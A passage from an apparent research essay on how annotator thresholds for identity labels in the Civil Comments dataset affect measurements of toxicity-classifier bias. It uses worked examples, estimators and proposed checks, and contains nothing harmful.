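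The same annotators are right 98 percent of the time on unrelated comments, so adding more of them does make the majority label more accurate there. An overall accuracy figure would hide the difference between these comments and those with the coded reference. If one comment in a hundred contains the reference and the rest are unrelated, the average annotator is right about 97 percent of the time. That is far above what Condorcet's theorem requires, but the majority still misses nearly every reference.

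The other assumption, independence, fails just as easily. Annotators who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because common causes influence them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, language and concepts among these causes. Civil Comments annotators also shared a fixed list of options and a lack of context. If a slang term is too new or local for most of them to know, they will tend to miss it together.

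Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of references to a group are plain, and annotators tick them with probability 0.95, while the other 20 percent are coded, with the probability of 0.27 used above. On average, an annotator ticks the box for 81.4 percent of references. If the answers were independent at that rate, at least half of ten annotators would tick the box for 99.6 percent of references. The actual figure in this example is 82 percent, because nearly all the plain references reach the threshold and nearly all the coded ones fall short. A single annotator would already find 81 percent, and with hundreds of annotators the figure settles at 80 percent.

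The answers in this example are dependent because one annotator's miss means the comment is probably coded. After one miss, the chance that the next annotator ticks the box falls from 81 to 42 percent. If coded and plain comments are considered separately, the answers are independent, but annotators are wrong about the coded ones more often than they are right. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The more shared causes an analyst holds fixed to make independence plausible, the more likely it is that most people are wrong in some of the resulting cases.

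In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption fails when jurors learn about the fact in question through shared evidence. Jurors in court usually do, and annotators all read the same text. If the wording is ambiguous, asking a thousand people will establish how people read it, but it may not establish which group the writer had in mind.

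*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gives a real example of dependence, though with votes from models instead of people. Its three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings had accuracies of 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94.3 percent of the time. The actual figure was 87.7 percent, one point above the best single classifier. All three used the same underlying model with different inputs. The paper describes the correlation between them as weak, but it was strong enough to remove most of the possible gain.

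Collecting more answers until people agree does not correct for shared ignorance either. Klu and Sethi had people label difficult comments and counted the judgments needed to reach an agreement threshold of 0.7. The 337 comments took 2,623 judgments, or 7.8 per comment, when annotators worked without help, and between 5.7 and 5.9 per comment when software highlighted possible identity terms. Such a rule collects more answers on comments that divide annotators. In the invented case, however, 59 percent of the coded comments would have at least four "no" answers from the first five people, and the process would stop there with the wrong label.

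### Ticks spread over several labels

The votes on a real comment may have split the same way as those on the bicycle licensing comment. It is the comment containing the word "gay" that Reyero Lobo and colleagues list as missed, and it begins "Me too Neko. Good Lord the gay brings out the worst in some 'TradCaths'" (traditional Catholics). Four of its ten annotators ticked "homosexual" and one ticked "other sexual orientation". Taken separately, the shares of 0.4 and 0.1 both fall short of one half, so the merged LGBTQ label of Koh and colleagues would be 0.

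Pooling the labels first could change the result. If the tick for "other sexual orientation" came from a fifth person, half of the annotators saw a reference to sexual orientation, and the comment passes under "at least half". If it came from one of the four, the pooled share stays at 0.4 and the comment fails. In general, the pooled share is between the largest single share and the sum of the shares.

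Reyero Lobo and colleagues require half of the annotators to give "at least one of the identity labels of that group". This could mean that a single label has to reach half, or that half of the annotators have to tick any label in the category. They count the "TradCaths" comment as missed, so either they applied the threshold to each label or one person ticked both boxes. Jigsaw's file of individual answers could show which, if the comment is in the training data that the file covers.

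Chance also affects whether this comment gets the label. Four ticks out of ten are only an estimate of how often people in the pool would tick "homosexual". If the true rate were exactly 0.4, at least half of a new group of ten would tick it 37 percent of the time, which would give the comment the label. With a group of four, this would happen 52 percent of the time.

A better questionnaire can avoid the need to pool afterward. In the data that Sachdeva and colleagues used, annotators first chose broad categories, such as sexual orientation or religion, and then the groups within them. An annotator who saw a reference to sexual orientation but was unsure of the exact group still counted toward the category. Agreement on the target groups was moderate, between 0.6 and 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient that corrects for chance. Those figures cover supportive as well as hateful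 comments, but they come from a different question, so they can't be applied to Civil Comments.

Pooling labels combines their false ticks as well as their correct ones. If an annotator falsely ticks each of the five labels behind the LGBTQ label in WILDS with probability 0.02, independently, the chance of at least one false tick is 9.6 percent. With ten annotators, an unrelated comment then gets the LGBTQ label 0.14 percent of the time if the threshold is five annotators, 6.4 percent if it is three and 64 percent if it is one. A threshold low enough to catch references to one small group may therefore be much too low for a pooled category.

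### One half, a lower threshold or a calculated one

A threshold of one half has a formal justification. A theorem in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) states that majority vote makes the fewest errors possible when "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and an odd number of independent voters are each right with the same probability, greater than one half. Studies that share this threshold are also easier to compare, and a few careless annotators can rarely create a label. A researcher who knows nothing about the annotators' error rates cannot justify a different threshold by calculation.

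However, identity labels do not meet the theorem's conditions, because "yes" and "no" are far from equally likely. By Borkan and colleagues' count, only about 0.6 percent of the labeled comments mention transgender people. A group's rarity is a reason for a stricter threshold. If annotators were right 80 percent of the time, whether or not a comment mentioned transgender people, the rule with the fewest errors would require seven ticks out of ten.

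But ticks and blanks are unlikely to be equally reliable. Annotators need a reason to tick a box, while a tired or hurried annotator leaves it blank by default. In the invented case, an annotator is 13.5 times as likely to tick the box for a coded reference as for an unrelated comment (0.27 against 0.02), but only about a quarter less likely to leave it blank (0.73 against 0.98). It therefore takes almost nine blanks to cancel the evidence of one tick, whereas a threshold of one half lets one blank cancel one tick. This is the main argument for a lower threshold, and it depends on false ticks being rare.

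How far to lower the threshold depends also on what each kind of error costs. Let π be the proportion of comments that refer to the group, *c*ₘ the cost of a missed reference and *c*f the cost of a false label. The expected cost per comment of requiring *k* ticks is

cost(*k*) = π × *c*ₘ × P(fewer than *k* ticks, if the comment refers to the group) + (1 − π) × *c*f × P(at least *k* ticks, if it does not).

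The user picks the *k* with the lowest weighted error total, where each error of the less serious kind counts as 1. The next table gives these totals for 10,000 invented comments with ten annotators each. Of these comments, 100 contain the coded reference and 9,900 are unrelated.

| Ticks required | Missed references | False labels | Errors cost the same | A miss costs 10 times as much | A false label costs 10 times as much |
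|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1,811 | 1,815 | 1,854 | 18,114 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 160.2 | 180 | **362** | 1,622 |
| 3 | 46.6 | 8.6 | **55** | 475 | 132 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 0.3 | 73 | 728 | **76** |
| 5 | 89.6 | under 0.1 | 90 | 896 | 90 |

Requiring three ticks is best when a miss and a false label are equally bad, two when a miss is ten times as bad as a false label, and four when a false label is ten times as bad as a miss. Requiring five is best only when a false label is more than about 57 times as bad as a miss. Someone looking for comments for a person to reread may well accept more false labels, while someone who needs a clean sample of comments about one group will set the threshold higher. The effect of either choice on a measurement of bias has to be worked out separately.

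Equivalently, a comment should get the label when the probability that it refers to the group, given its ticks, is at least *c*f / (*c*f + *c*ₘ). With equal costs, this is one half. This probability is different from the share of annotators who ticked the comment, which is what the usual threshold of one half applies to. Among the 10,000 comments, one with exactly three ticks out of ten has a share of 0.3 but a 76 percent probability of referring to the group. With two ticks, the probability is 15 percent.

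Koh and colleagues' benchmark treats a toxicity classifier's false positives and false negatives alike, but they note that a deployed system might weight them differently or move its classification threshold. In the city council study, requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision (the share of positive labels that are correct), at 0.930. Accepting a "yes" from either of two gave the highest recall (the share of true cases found), at 0.854. Taking the majority of three gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.832. No rule was best on all three measures, so the choice depended on which errors mattered more.

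The calculation's weak point is its assumption that false ticks are spread evenly over all unrelated comments. Real ones probably cluster on misleading comments, such as one about black paint. Suppose annotators tick the box for 99 of the 9,900 unrelated comments with probability 0.27, the same as for a real coded reference. If missed references and false labels count equally, any threshold of four or more ticks then produces about 100 errors, no better than labeling nothing, and a threshold of three produces 108. The number of ticks can't separate the references from the misleading comments, and a lower threshold lets in more of both.

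Borkan and colleagues report no error rates for the identity questions, so which situation is closer to Civil Comments still has to be measured. To estimate the proportion of real references at each annotator share, a user could sample comments with that share and have well-informed readers check them. The proportion at a share of 0.3, for example, can be compared directly with *c*f / (*c*f + *c*ₘ), without assuming that annotators answer independently or make mistakes at a constant rate. The user would have to do this separately for each group, and for small and large numbers of annotators, because three ticks out of ten for "female" may mean something very different from one out of three for "transgender".

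## How the threshold changes measurements of bias

A comment that falls just short of the threshold usually stays in a bias test, but it is counted in the background, the set of comments that the identity group is compared with. At a threshold of one half, a comment about transgender people with an annotator share of 0.4 belongs to the background, along with comments about unrelated topics such as bus fares. The test then measures bias about transgender people using only the references that at least half of the annotators recognized.

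### The measures

The usual measures all need the identity label to form the subgroup. Let *s* be a comment's annotator share for the group and *t* the identity threshold. Let *f* be the classifier's toxicity score and *c* the score at which a moderator treats a comment as toxic. The *false positive rate* is the proportion of a group's non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flags:

FPR(*t*) = (non-toxic comments with *s* ≥ *t* and *f* ≥ *c*) / (non-toxic comments with *s* ≥ *t*).

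This rate changes with *c*, which differs between websites. Borkan and colleagues therefore prefer measures based on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment, *x*⁺, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, *x*⁻. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for guessing. Three of their measures differ only in where the two comments come from. Koh and colleagues instead report the lowest accuracy across all groups.

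| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(*f*(*x*⁺) > *f*(*x*⁻)), both from the subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(*f*(*x*⁺) > *f*(*x*⁻)), *x*⁺ from the background, *x*⁻ from the subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
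| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(*f*(*x*⁺) > *f*(*x*⁻)), *x*⁺ from the subgroup, *x*⁻ from the background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so the classifier is likely to miss them |
| Worst-group accuracy | The minimum, over groups *g* and toxicity labels *y*, of P(correct, given *s* ≥ *t* for *g* and label *y*) | The classifier often misjudges the toxic or the harmless comments of at least one group |

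In WILDS, the minimum accuracy covers 16 groups, because the comments for each of the eight identities are split into toxic and non-toxic. On non-toxic comments, accuracy is one minus the false positive rate. Koh and colleagues avoided Subgroup AUC because it can be high even when a classifier gives every comment about Muslims too high a score. Such a classifier works well only if the moderator can set a separate threshold *c* for each group.

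*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* still uses these AUCs. It reports a classifier with an overall AUC of 0.940 but, for comments mentioning white people, a Subgroup AUC of 0.763, a BPSN AUC of 0.780 and a BNSP AUC of 0.948. The low BPSN AUC means that harmless comments mentioning white people often scored higher than toxic comments that didn't mention them. Giving more weight to small groups in training raised the BPSN AUC to 0.884 but lowered the BNSP AUC to 0.830, so the classifier became worse at ranking toxic comments mentioning white people above harmless comments that didn't.

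The measures that Borkan and colleagues call "threshold-agnostic" are independent only of *c*. All three AUCs still depend on *t*, which determines which comments belong to the subgroup and which to the background. Borkan and colleagues object to earlier measures because the choice of a threshold can change the results drastically, and the same objection applies to *t*. Their paper doesn't state a value for *t*, but they probably used about one half, because their group sizes are close to those produced by majority vote in the WILDS test set. Their counts for men and women amount to 11.0 and 13.2 percent of the 405,130 training comments with identity annotations, compared with 10.7 and 12.3 percent in the WILDS test set.

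### One classifier, several results

Suppose 1,400 non-toxic comments may mention a group. In 1,000 of them, the reference is clear, with a share of 0.9, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 percent. In the other 400, the reference is contested, with a share of 0.3, and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but a classifier that reacts to a group's name could well behave this way, because coded comments often leave the name out.

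The opposite can also happen. If contested comments contain slang that the classifier mistakes for insults, it may flag 20 percent of them and only 5 percent of the clear ones.

| Rule | Clear 20%, contested 5% | Clear 5%, contested 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of one half | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Threshold of 0.3, so all 1,400 count | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Each comment weighted by its share | 18.2% | 6.8% |

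The weighted figure in the first column is (0.9 × 200 + 0.3 × 20) / (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 400), or 186 / 1,020. The usual threshold overstates the rate for the full set of 1,400 in the first column and understates it in the second. A researcher who doesn't know how the classifier treats contested comments can't tell whether the rate measured with the usual threshold is too high or too low.

Lowering the threshold changes the false positive rate by

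(added comments / comments now in the subgroup) × (rate among the added comments − previous rate).

In the first column, this is 400/1,400 × (5 − 20), or −4.3 percentage points. The threshold therefore matters little if a group has few contested comments, or if the classifier treats contested and clear comments alike.

A change of this size can reverse the result of a test. Suppose the second column also included a background of 20,000 non-toxic comments, of which the classifier wrongly flags 4 percent. At a threshold of one half, the contested comments count as background and raise its rate of wrong flags to 4.3 percent, so the gap between the group and the background is 0.7 points. At a threshold of 0.3, the gap is 5.3 points. A developer who accepts gaps of up to 2 points would pass the classifier at one half and reject it at 0.3.

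The AUCs change for the same reason. Suppose the classifier scores toxic background comments higher than the clear harmless comments in 80 percent of pairs, and higher than the contested ones in 95 percent. The BPSN AUC is then 0.80 at a threshold of one half. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises it to 0.843 with the same classifier, if the set of toxic background comments stays the same.

The correct rate depends on whether the contested comments refer to the group. If all of them do, the true rate in the first column is 15.7 percent. If none do, but all the clear ones do, it is 20 percent. The weighted rate lies between the two but isn't necessarily correct.

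A group's false positive rate can depend heavily on which texts are included for that group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that, in hate speech tests, the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs the group has reclaimed, and such test items exist only for some groups. Comparing the same sentence across groups shrank the gaps in false positives toward zero, but the gaps in missed hate speech remained. An identity threshold could create similar differences in Civil Comments if it removes comments with coded or reclaimed terms from one group's set but has little effect on another's.

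### Rules in published studies

Published studies use different thresholds. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, counted an identity as mentioned if at least one annotator ticked it. Under this rule, 226,234 of the 405,130 comments, or 56 percent, mention an identity. Of these, 14.9 percent are toxic, compared with 6.8 percent of the others. Their models trained on the original, unbalanced data had a false positive rate two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity as for those that don't. Under this rule, one annotator's mistake can put an unrelated comment into the subgroup, as the binomial model showed, so these figures are not comparable with those from studies that require half of the annotators to tick the identity.

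Code published by Community Data Science, which appears to belong to the study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, checks whether any single label in a category has a vote share of 0.5 or more, so ties count. Its list of sexual orientation labels contains heterosexual, bisexual and "other" but leaves out homosexual, by far the most common of the four. The omission does not affect the study's results on race and ethnicity, but anyone reusing the code to study comments about sexual orientation would miss most of them.

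The effect of a threshold can be harder to predict when a study has rules for comments with more than one identity. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* excludes comments with two identities in one category, so lowering the threshold can make a group smaller. A comment with a share of 0.9 for "female" and 0.3 for "male" counts as a comment about women at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.3 it has two gender labels and is excluded. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection* keeps only the first identity that a comment mentions, so a lower threshold could move a comment from one group to another.

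The same study calculates confidence intervals by resampling its test comments 1,000 times. This accounts for the small size of groups such as the 83 comments on Jewish people, but every resample uses the same identity labels at the same threshold. The intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty about which comments belong in each group, and collecting more comments would not remove that uncertainty.

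### The WILDS baseline

The best-known accuracy figures for Civil Comments date from 2020, when Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, in the standard way. It reached 92.2 percent accuracy on average but only 57.4 percent on toxic comments that mention "other religions". The model was less accurate on toxic comments in general than on non-toxic ones, which make up most of the average, so mentioning a religion does not by itself explain the 35-point difference.

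A version trained to balance its errors on toxic and non-toxic comments shows the differences between groups more clearly. Its accuracy on toxic comments ranged from 69.2 percent for those mentioning Christians to 79.6 percent for those mentioning Black people, and was 72.0 percent for those mentioning other religions. Its accuracy on non-toxic comments was 92.6 percent for those mentioning Christians and 72.2 percent for those mentioning Black people, so the false positive rates were 7.4 and 27.8 percent.

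A different identity threshold could change the size of a gap that large, but it probably wouldn't erase or reverse it. Suppose a lower threshold doubled the number of non-toxic comments labeled as being about Black people, and the classifier wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the added ones. The group's false positive rate would fall to 16.4 percent, which is still more than twice the rate for Christians if their rate stayed the same.

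The 57.4 percent figure is less certain. It comes from 520 toxic comments, so sampling alone gives it a standard error of about 2 points. If a lower threshold added 260 toxic comments and the classifier got 75 percent of them right, the group's accuracy would rise to 63 percent, and another group might then have the lowest accuracy.

Koh and colleagues warn that toxicity labels may be noisier for some groups than for others, because annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention them. Even a good classifier would then appear less accurate on those groups, and the researchers say further work is needed to distinguish this from a fault in the classifier. Their warning concerns toxicity labels, but disagreement about whether a comment mentions a group also affects the result, because it changes which comments the test includes.

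### Weights instead of a threshold

Researchers in consumer finance face a similar problem. US lenders often may not ask applicants about race, so regulators have estimated each applicant's race from surname and address to check for discrimination. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared two ways of using such estimates. The *thresholded estimator* assigns applicants to a race if its probability exceeds a threshold and leaves out those it can't assign. The *weighted estimator* counts each applicant partly in every group. For an outcome *Y*, such as loan approval, and a group probability *w*, the weighted estimate of the group's average outcome is

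Σ *wᵢYᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

In one example, a lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighborhoods. Group A makes up 70 percent of the rich neighborhood and 30 percent of the poor one, and group B makes up the rest. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, a gap of 40 points. With a threshold of one half, everyone in the rich neighborhood is counted as A and everyone in the poor one as B, so the measured gap is 100 points. Weighting each applicant by the neighborhood's shares of A and B gives the correct gap of 40 points.

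In the second example, the lender favors group B within each neighborhood but still approves more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points. Thresholding gives an estimate of 46, and weighting reduces the error but still gives 18.4.

For a bias test on comments, the error of the thresholded estimator comes from two groups of comments. Let *e* be the proportion of comments above the threshold that do not refer to the group, and *m* the proportion of real references below it. Chen and colleagues' formula then simplifies to

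error = *e* × Δ₁ − *m* × Δ₂.

Here Δ₁ is the false positive rate of the wrongly included comments minus that of the real references above the threshold. Δ₂ is the false positive rate of the real references below the threshold minus that of the real references above it. If all 1,400 comments in the invented example refer to the group, *e* is zero, *m* is 400/1,400 and Δ₂ is −15 points in the first column. This gives the same error as before, +4.3 points. The thresholded estimate is correct if the false positive rate is the same for all three sets of comments, or if the two errors happen to cancel.

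The weighted estimator has a single source of error. Let *A* be 1 if a comment refers to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Z* be the information behind the weight. The error is then

−E[Cov(*A*, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A* = 1).

Weighting is correct if, among comments with the same information *Z*, the classifier flags those that refer to the group as often as those that don't. If it more often flags those that refer to the group, weighting understates the group's false positive rate.

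Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from location alone. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimator understated them. The overstatement shrank as the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5, but Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that lower thresholds are better, because two opposing errors were partly canceling out. The thresholded estimator could overstate or understate the gap between white applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander ones. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) also finds no consistent direction for the thresholded estimator's bias, and adds that even accurate race probabilities do not guarantee a correct result with either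 method.

Chen and colleagues point out that the condition for weighting holds automatically when a decision depends only on certain inputs and the group probability is based on all of them. Unlike a lender's decision, a toxicity classifier's output depends only on the text. Weighting would therefore work if each weight were the true probability, given the whole text, that the comment refers to the group.

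However, the share of annotators who tick a label can differ from that probability. In the earlier model of a coded term, a comment with three ticks out of ten had a 76 percent probability of referring to the group. Weighting contested comments at 0.76 and clear ones at 1 gives a rate of 16.5 percent in the first column instead of 18.2. Weighting by the raw share avoids a jump at one half, but it still gives too little weight to references that most annotators miss.

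### Corrections with stronger assumptions

More recent work replaces weighting with regression. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) treats the approval rate among people with the same race probabilities as a mixture of the rates for each race, and solves for those rates. The method mainly requires that the probabilities are accurate and that, once an applicant's true race is known, the surname or address used to estimate the probability gives no further information about the outcome.

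In a test on partly simulated data based on Los Angeles mortgages from 2023, regression combined with race probabilities that took income into account reduced the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The test introduced both changes at once, so the improvement does not come from regression alone.

The invented comments show what happens when these conditions fail. Treat the share as an accurate probability, and let *a* be the false positive rate for comments that refer to the group and *b* the rate for those that don't. The first column gives two equations:

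0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 20%
0.3*a* + 0.7*b* = 5%

The solution is *a* = 22.5 percent and *b* = −2.5 percent. A negative rate is impossible, so the assumptions can't both hold. The second column gives *a* = 2.5 percent and *b* = 27.5 percent, which is possible but fits poorly with the 4 percent in the background.

Identity labels are likely to violate the second condition. When nearly every annotator marks a comment as referring to a group, the comment tends to contain the group's name, and toxicity classifiers react to those names. The classifier's error rate then depends on how easy the reference is to recognize, even among comments that all refer to the group. Regression is useful here mainly as a check, because an impossible result shows that an assumption is wrong.

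Other research bounds the error without correcting it. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly changed up to half of the group labels in training data on income and on manipulated videos. The more labels they changed, the worse existing methods became at keeping AUCs similar across groups. They also proved that if a model satisfies their fairness condition on the noisy groups, it can violate the condition on the true groups by at most the total variation distance between the noisy and true groups' distributions, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1.

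The same kind of limit applies to a false positive rate. If all 1,400 invented comments refer to the group and the threshold keeps only 1,000, the distance is 400/1,400, or 0.286. The measured rate can then be off by up to 28.6 percentage points, although the actual error in the example is 4.3 points. The limit covers the worst case, but it is too wide to be of much help in reporting a result.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) adjusts a model's predictions to make them fairer when group membership is unknown. Here too, methods that replaced group probabilities with hard labels failed to achieve meaningful fairness. The study concerns predicted groups rather than shares of annotator votes, so it supports keeping the uncertainty but not any particular way of weighting votes.

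### Checking a sample of comments

TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer a correction that can use direct evidence about a classifier's errors. They studied the effect of putting a classifier's output into a regression as if it were correct. On Civil Comments, Perspective API agreed with the human toxicity labels 92 percent of the time. Yet its labels made comments with more likes appear slightly less toxic, and the human labels showed no such relationship. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 published studies that used text classifiers, for regressions or other purposes, and found only one that corrected for the classifier's errors.

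Their method models the errors explicitly. Let *X* be the true category, *W* the imperfect label and *Y* the outcome. Then

P(*Y*, *W*) = Σₓ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*) × P(*W* | *Y*, *X* = *x*) × P(*X* = *x*).

In a bias test, *X* would be whether a comment really refers to the group, *W* the annotators' ticks, and *Y* whether the classifier flags the comment. The middle term allows the reliability of the ticks to depend on whether the classifier flags the comment, while the regression on shares assumes it does not. To estimate this term, the researcher needs some comments for which *X* is known.

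TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the method for a different purpose, to correct Perspective's toxicity labels with a random sample of 10,000 human labels. They treated the human labels as the truth, including those for what they call identity disclosure. They acknowledge that human annotators also make mistakes, and that correcting the annotators' errors and Perspective's at once would require more complicated models and further assumptions.

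A bias test can use a simpler correction if well-informed readers check some comments at each level of the annotator share. Suppose they find that 950 of the 1,000 clear comments really refer to the group, as do half of a sample from the 400 contested ones. The estimated total is then 950 clear and 200 contested references. If the false positive rate is 20 percent for the clear references and 5 percent for the contested ones, the group's overall rate is (190 + 10) / 1,150, or 17.4 percent. This calculation doesn't require an accurate share or the independence condition, but the readers must be right.

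The sample of contested comments could be small. If readers check 200 of them and confirm 100, a rate of 5 percent estimated from those 100 has a standard error of about 2 points. Contested references make up 17 percent of the total, so this adds only about 0.4 points to the uncertainty of the group's overall rate. Readers would need to check a larger proportion of the comments for rare groups.

### A test at several thresholds

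A published comparison of several identity thresholds on Civil Comments does not seem to exist. Anyone with a toxicity classifier could carry one out on the released data:

1. Keep only comments that went to identity annotators, and use a classifier that did not train on them.
2. Hold the classifier's scores, the toxicity labels and *c* constant, so that only the identity labels change.
3. For each group, calculate the false positive rate and the three AUCs at several thresholds, such as any tick, 0.3, 0.5, more than 0.5 and 0.7. Add the version weighted by share.
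4. Report the number of toxic and non-toxic comments at each threshold, and name the group with the worst accuracy.
5. Repeat the analysis for comments with few and with many annotators.

The first step rules out some popular tools. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) notes that three widely available classifiers, including Detoxify-unbiased, were trained at least partly on Civil Comments labels, so their results might look better on those comments than on new ones.

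If the background contains every comment below the threshold, changing the threshold changes both the subgroup and the background. A tester can keep the background fixed by using only comments with no ticks for the group, then repeat the test with the usual background to see how much that choice matters. The subgroups at different thresholds also overlap, since every comment that passes 0.7 also passes 0.5. To find out whether the results at two thresholds really differ, the tester should therefore resample the comments and recalculate both results each time, rather than compare two separate confidence intervals.

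*"You" Is Not Toxic* varies the threshold for toxicity votes, not identity votes. To compare a language model with human annotators, it selects the comments with the highest shares of toxic votes, taking exactly as many as the model flags. A tester could compare identity labels from annotators with those from a word list in the same way. If both methods put the same number of comments in each subgroup, a difference in the bias figures could not come merely from one method labeling more comments.

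Results for separate ranges of the share are more informative than results at thresholds alone. If a study reports the number of non-toxic comments and the false positive rate for shares above 0 and below 0.3, from 0.3 to below 0.5, and 0.5 or above, readers can calculate the rate at any of these thresholds. They can also see whether the classifier treats contested comments differently, which a single rate at a threshold of 0.5 would not show.

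None of the ten annotators connected the gender dysphoria comment with LGBT+ people, so it stays out of that subgroup at every threshold above zero. To estimate how many such comments there are, and how the classifier treats them, someone has to read a sample of the comments with a share of zero.

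## Why it matters that the annotators are unknown

Users of the data cannot find out whether any of the ten people who labeled the gender dysphoria comment was transgender or had seen the term before. The same problem applies to every low annotator share in Civil Comments. If two of ten annotators ticked an identity label, they may have done so by mistake on a comment about something else, or they may have been the only two who understood the comment.

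### What users can learn about the annotators

The individual answers come with a code for each annotator, so a user can follow one person's answers from comment to comment. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues used this to compare the toxicity ratings of 8,034 annotators with the aggregated toxicity labels, one identity at a time, and sorted the annotators into six clusters. One cluster, with 1,044 people, agreed poorly with the aggregated labels for every identity. Three small clusters agreed well in general but much less on comments about one group (people with a mental illness, women or Buddhists, depending on the cluster). Each cluster might reflect a shared background, a shared misreading of the instructions or haste, and users cannot tell which from the released answers. The researchers left the identity answers for later work.

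Little is known about the annotators. The Perspective API website refers readers to the Kaggle competition page and to Borkan and colleagues for details of the data. Borkan and colleagues explain the questions and the options, but they call the annotators only "crowd raters" and give no country, first language, recruitment method, pay rate or demographic figures. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, who cite the Kaggle page and are particularly interested in annotators' backgrounds, add only the name of the platform, Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing company that Appen later bought. The comments are in English, but this doesn't show the annotators' first language, since people with many first languages label English text.

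Without knowing which countries the annotators are from, it is hard to guess even the balance of men and women among them. According to earlier research cited in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, women are the majority of crowd workers in the United States but a minority in most other countries.

Jigsaw mentioned efforts to enforce accuracy when it explained why some comments went to thousands of people, but it did not describe those efforts. The comments may have been test questions, which a platform shows to many workers to find the careless ones. If so, Jigsaw's idea of a correct answer influenced who stayed in the pool. An annotator who took "snowflake" as an insult to gay people could have failed a question written by someone who did not. In their later study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying out of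 their screening questions to avoid imposing an answer. It is unknown whether Jigsaw took the same care with Civil Comments.

### The argument from missing information

The case for worrying about this gap has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's knowledge of the language used by and about a group depends partly on their background.
2. Users of Civil Comments do not know the backgrounds of its annotators.
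3. Users therefore cannot tell whether a low share means that a comment does not mention the group, or that few of the people asked would have recognized the mention.

The earlier model of a coded term shows how much can depend on the pool of annotators. The next table uses the same probabilities, with ten annotators per comment and one coded reference per hundred comments, and adds a second pool in which more people know the term.

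| | One annotator in ten knows the term | Four in ten know it |
|---|---|---|
| Coded references that pass "at least half" | 10% | 57% |
| Coded references that get no tick at all | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a comment with exactly two ticks is a coded reference | 15% | 3.5% |

Two ticks are weaker evidence of a reference in the better-informed pool, because a real reference would usually get more. A user who doesn't know which pool annotated the data cannot tell whether the 15 percent or the 3.5 percent figure applies.

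The second premise holds for demographic facts, but the conclusion is too strong. A user who already knows a coded term can find every comment containing it and see how many annotators ticked the group. If hardly any ticked it across a few hundred comments about gender dysphoria, most of the pool probably did not make the connection, whatever their backgrounds. This check needs no personal information, but it works only for terms the user thinks to look up.

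The conclusion also leaves out other causes of a low share. Ticks may have been divided among several options, as on the bicycle licensing comment. Some annotators may also have recognized a reference but decided it did not count. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the ethics of crowdsourced labeling, cites research in which workers tried to guess what the client wanted instead of resolving ambiguities for themselves. An annotator who guessed that Jigsaw wanted only groups mentioned by name would have left the box blank for "gender dysphoria".

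The first premise has wide general support. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that beliefs, race, gender, geography and age influence how people interpret data. Denton and colleagues argue that the annotator's background affects even labels on medical texts, which may seem to be matters of fact. Whether a text mentions a group may also seem a matter of fact, unlike whether it is offensive. Denton and colleagues also cite a study of Twitter images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which annotators needed to know the local language and the gangs' activities. Recognizing a coded identity term takes similar knowledge. Most of the numerical evidence, however, is about toxicity.

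### Toxicity ratings from three pools of annotators

Goyal and colleagues, who worked at Google and Jigsaw, had three pools of US annotators rate the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. Members of one pool identified as African American, members of another as LGBTQ, and members of a control pool as neither. A contractor recruited English speakers aged 18 to 35, gave them 50 screening questions and chose the people who answered most accurately. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for 15 annotations per comment and 382,500 in total. The annotators judged toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and "identity attacks", meaning negative or hateful comments that target someone because of their identity.

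The table gives the odds that the control pool applied each label, divided by the odds for the other pool. A value below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with LGBTQ pool | Control compared with African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
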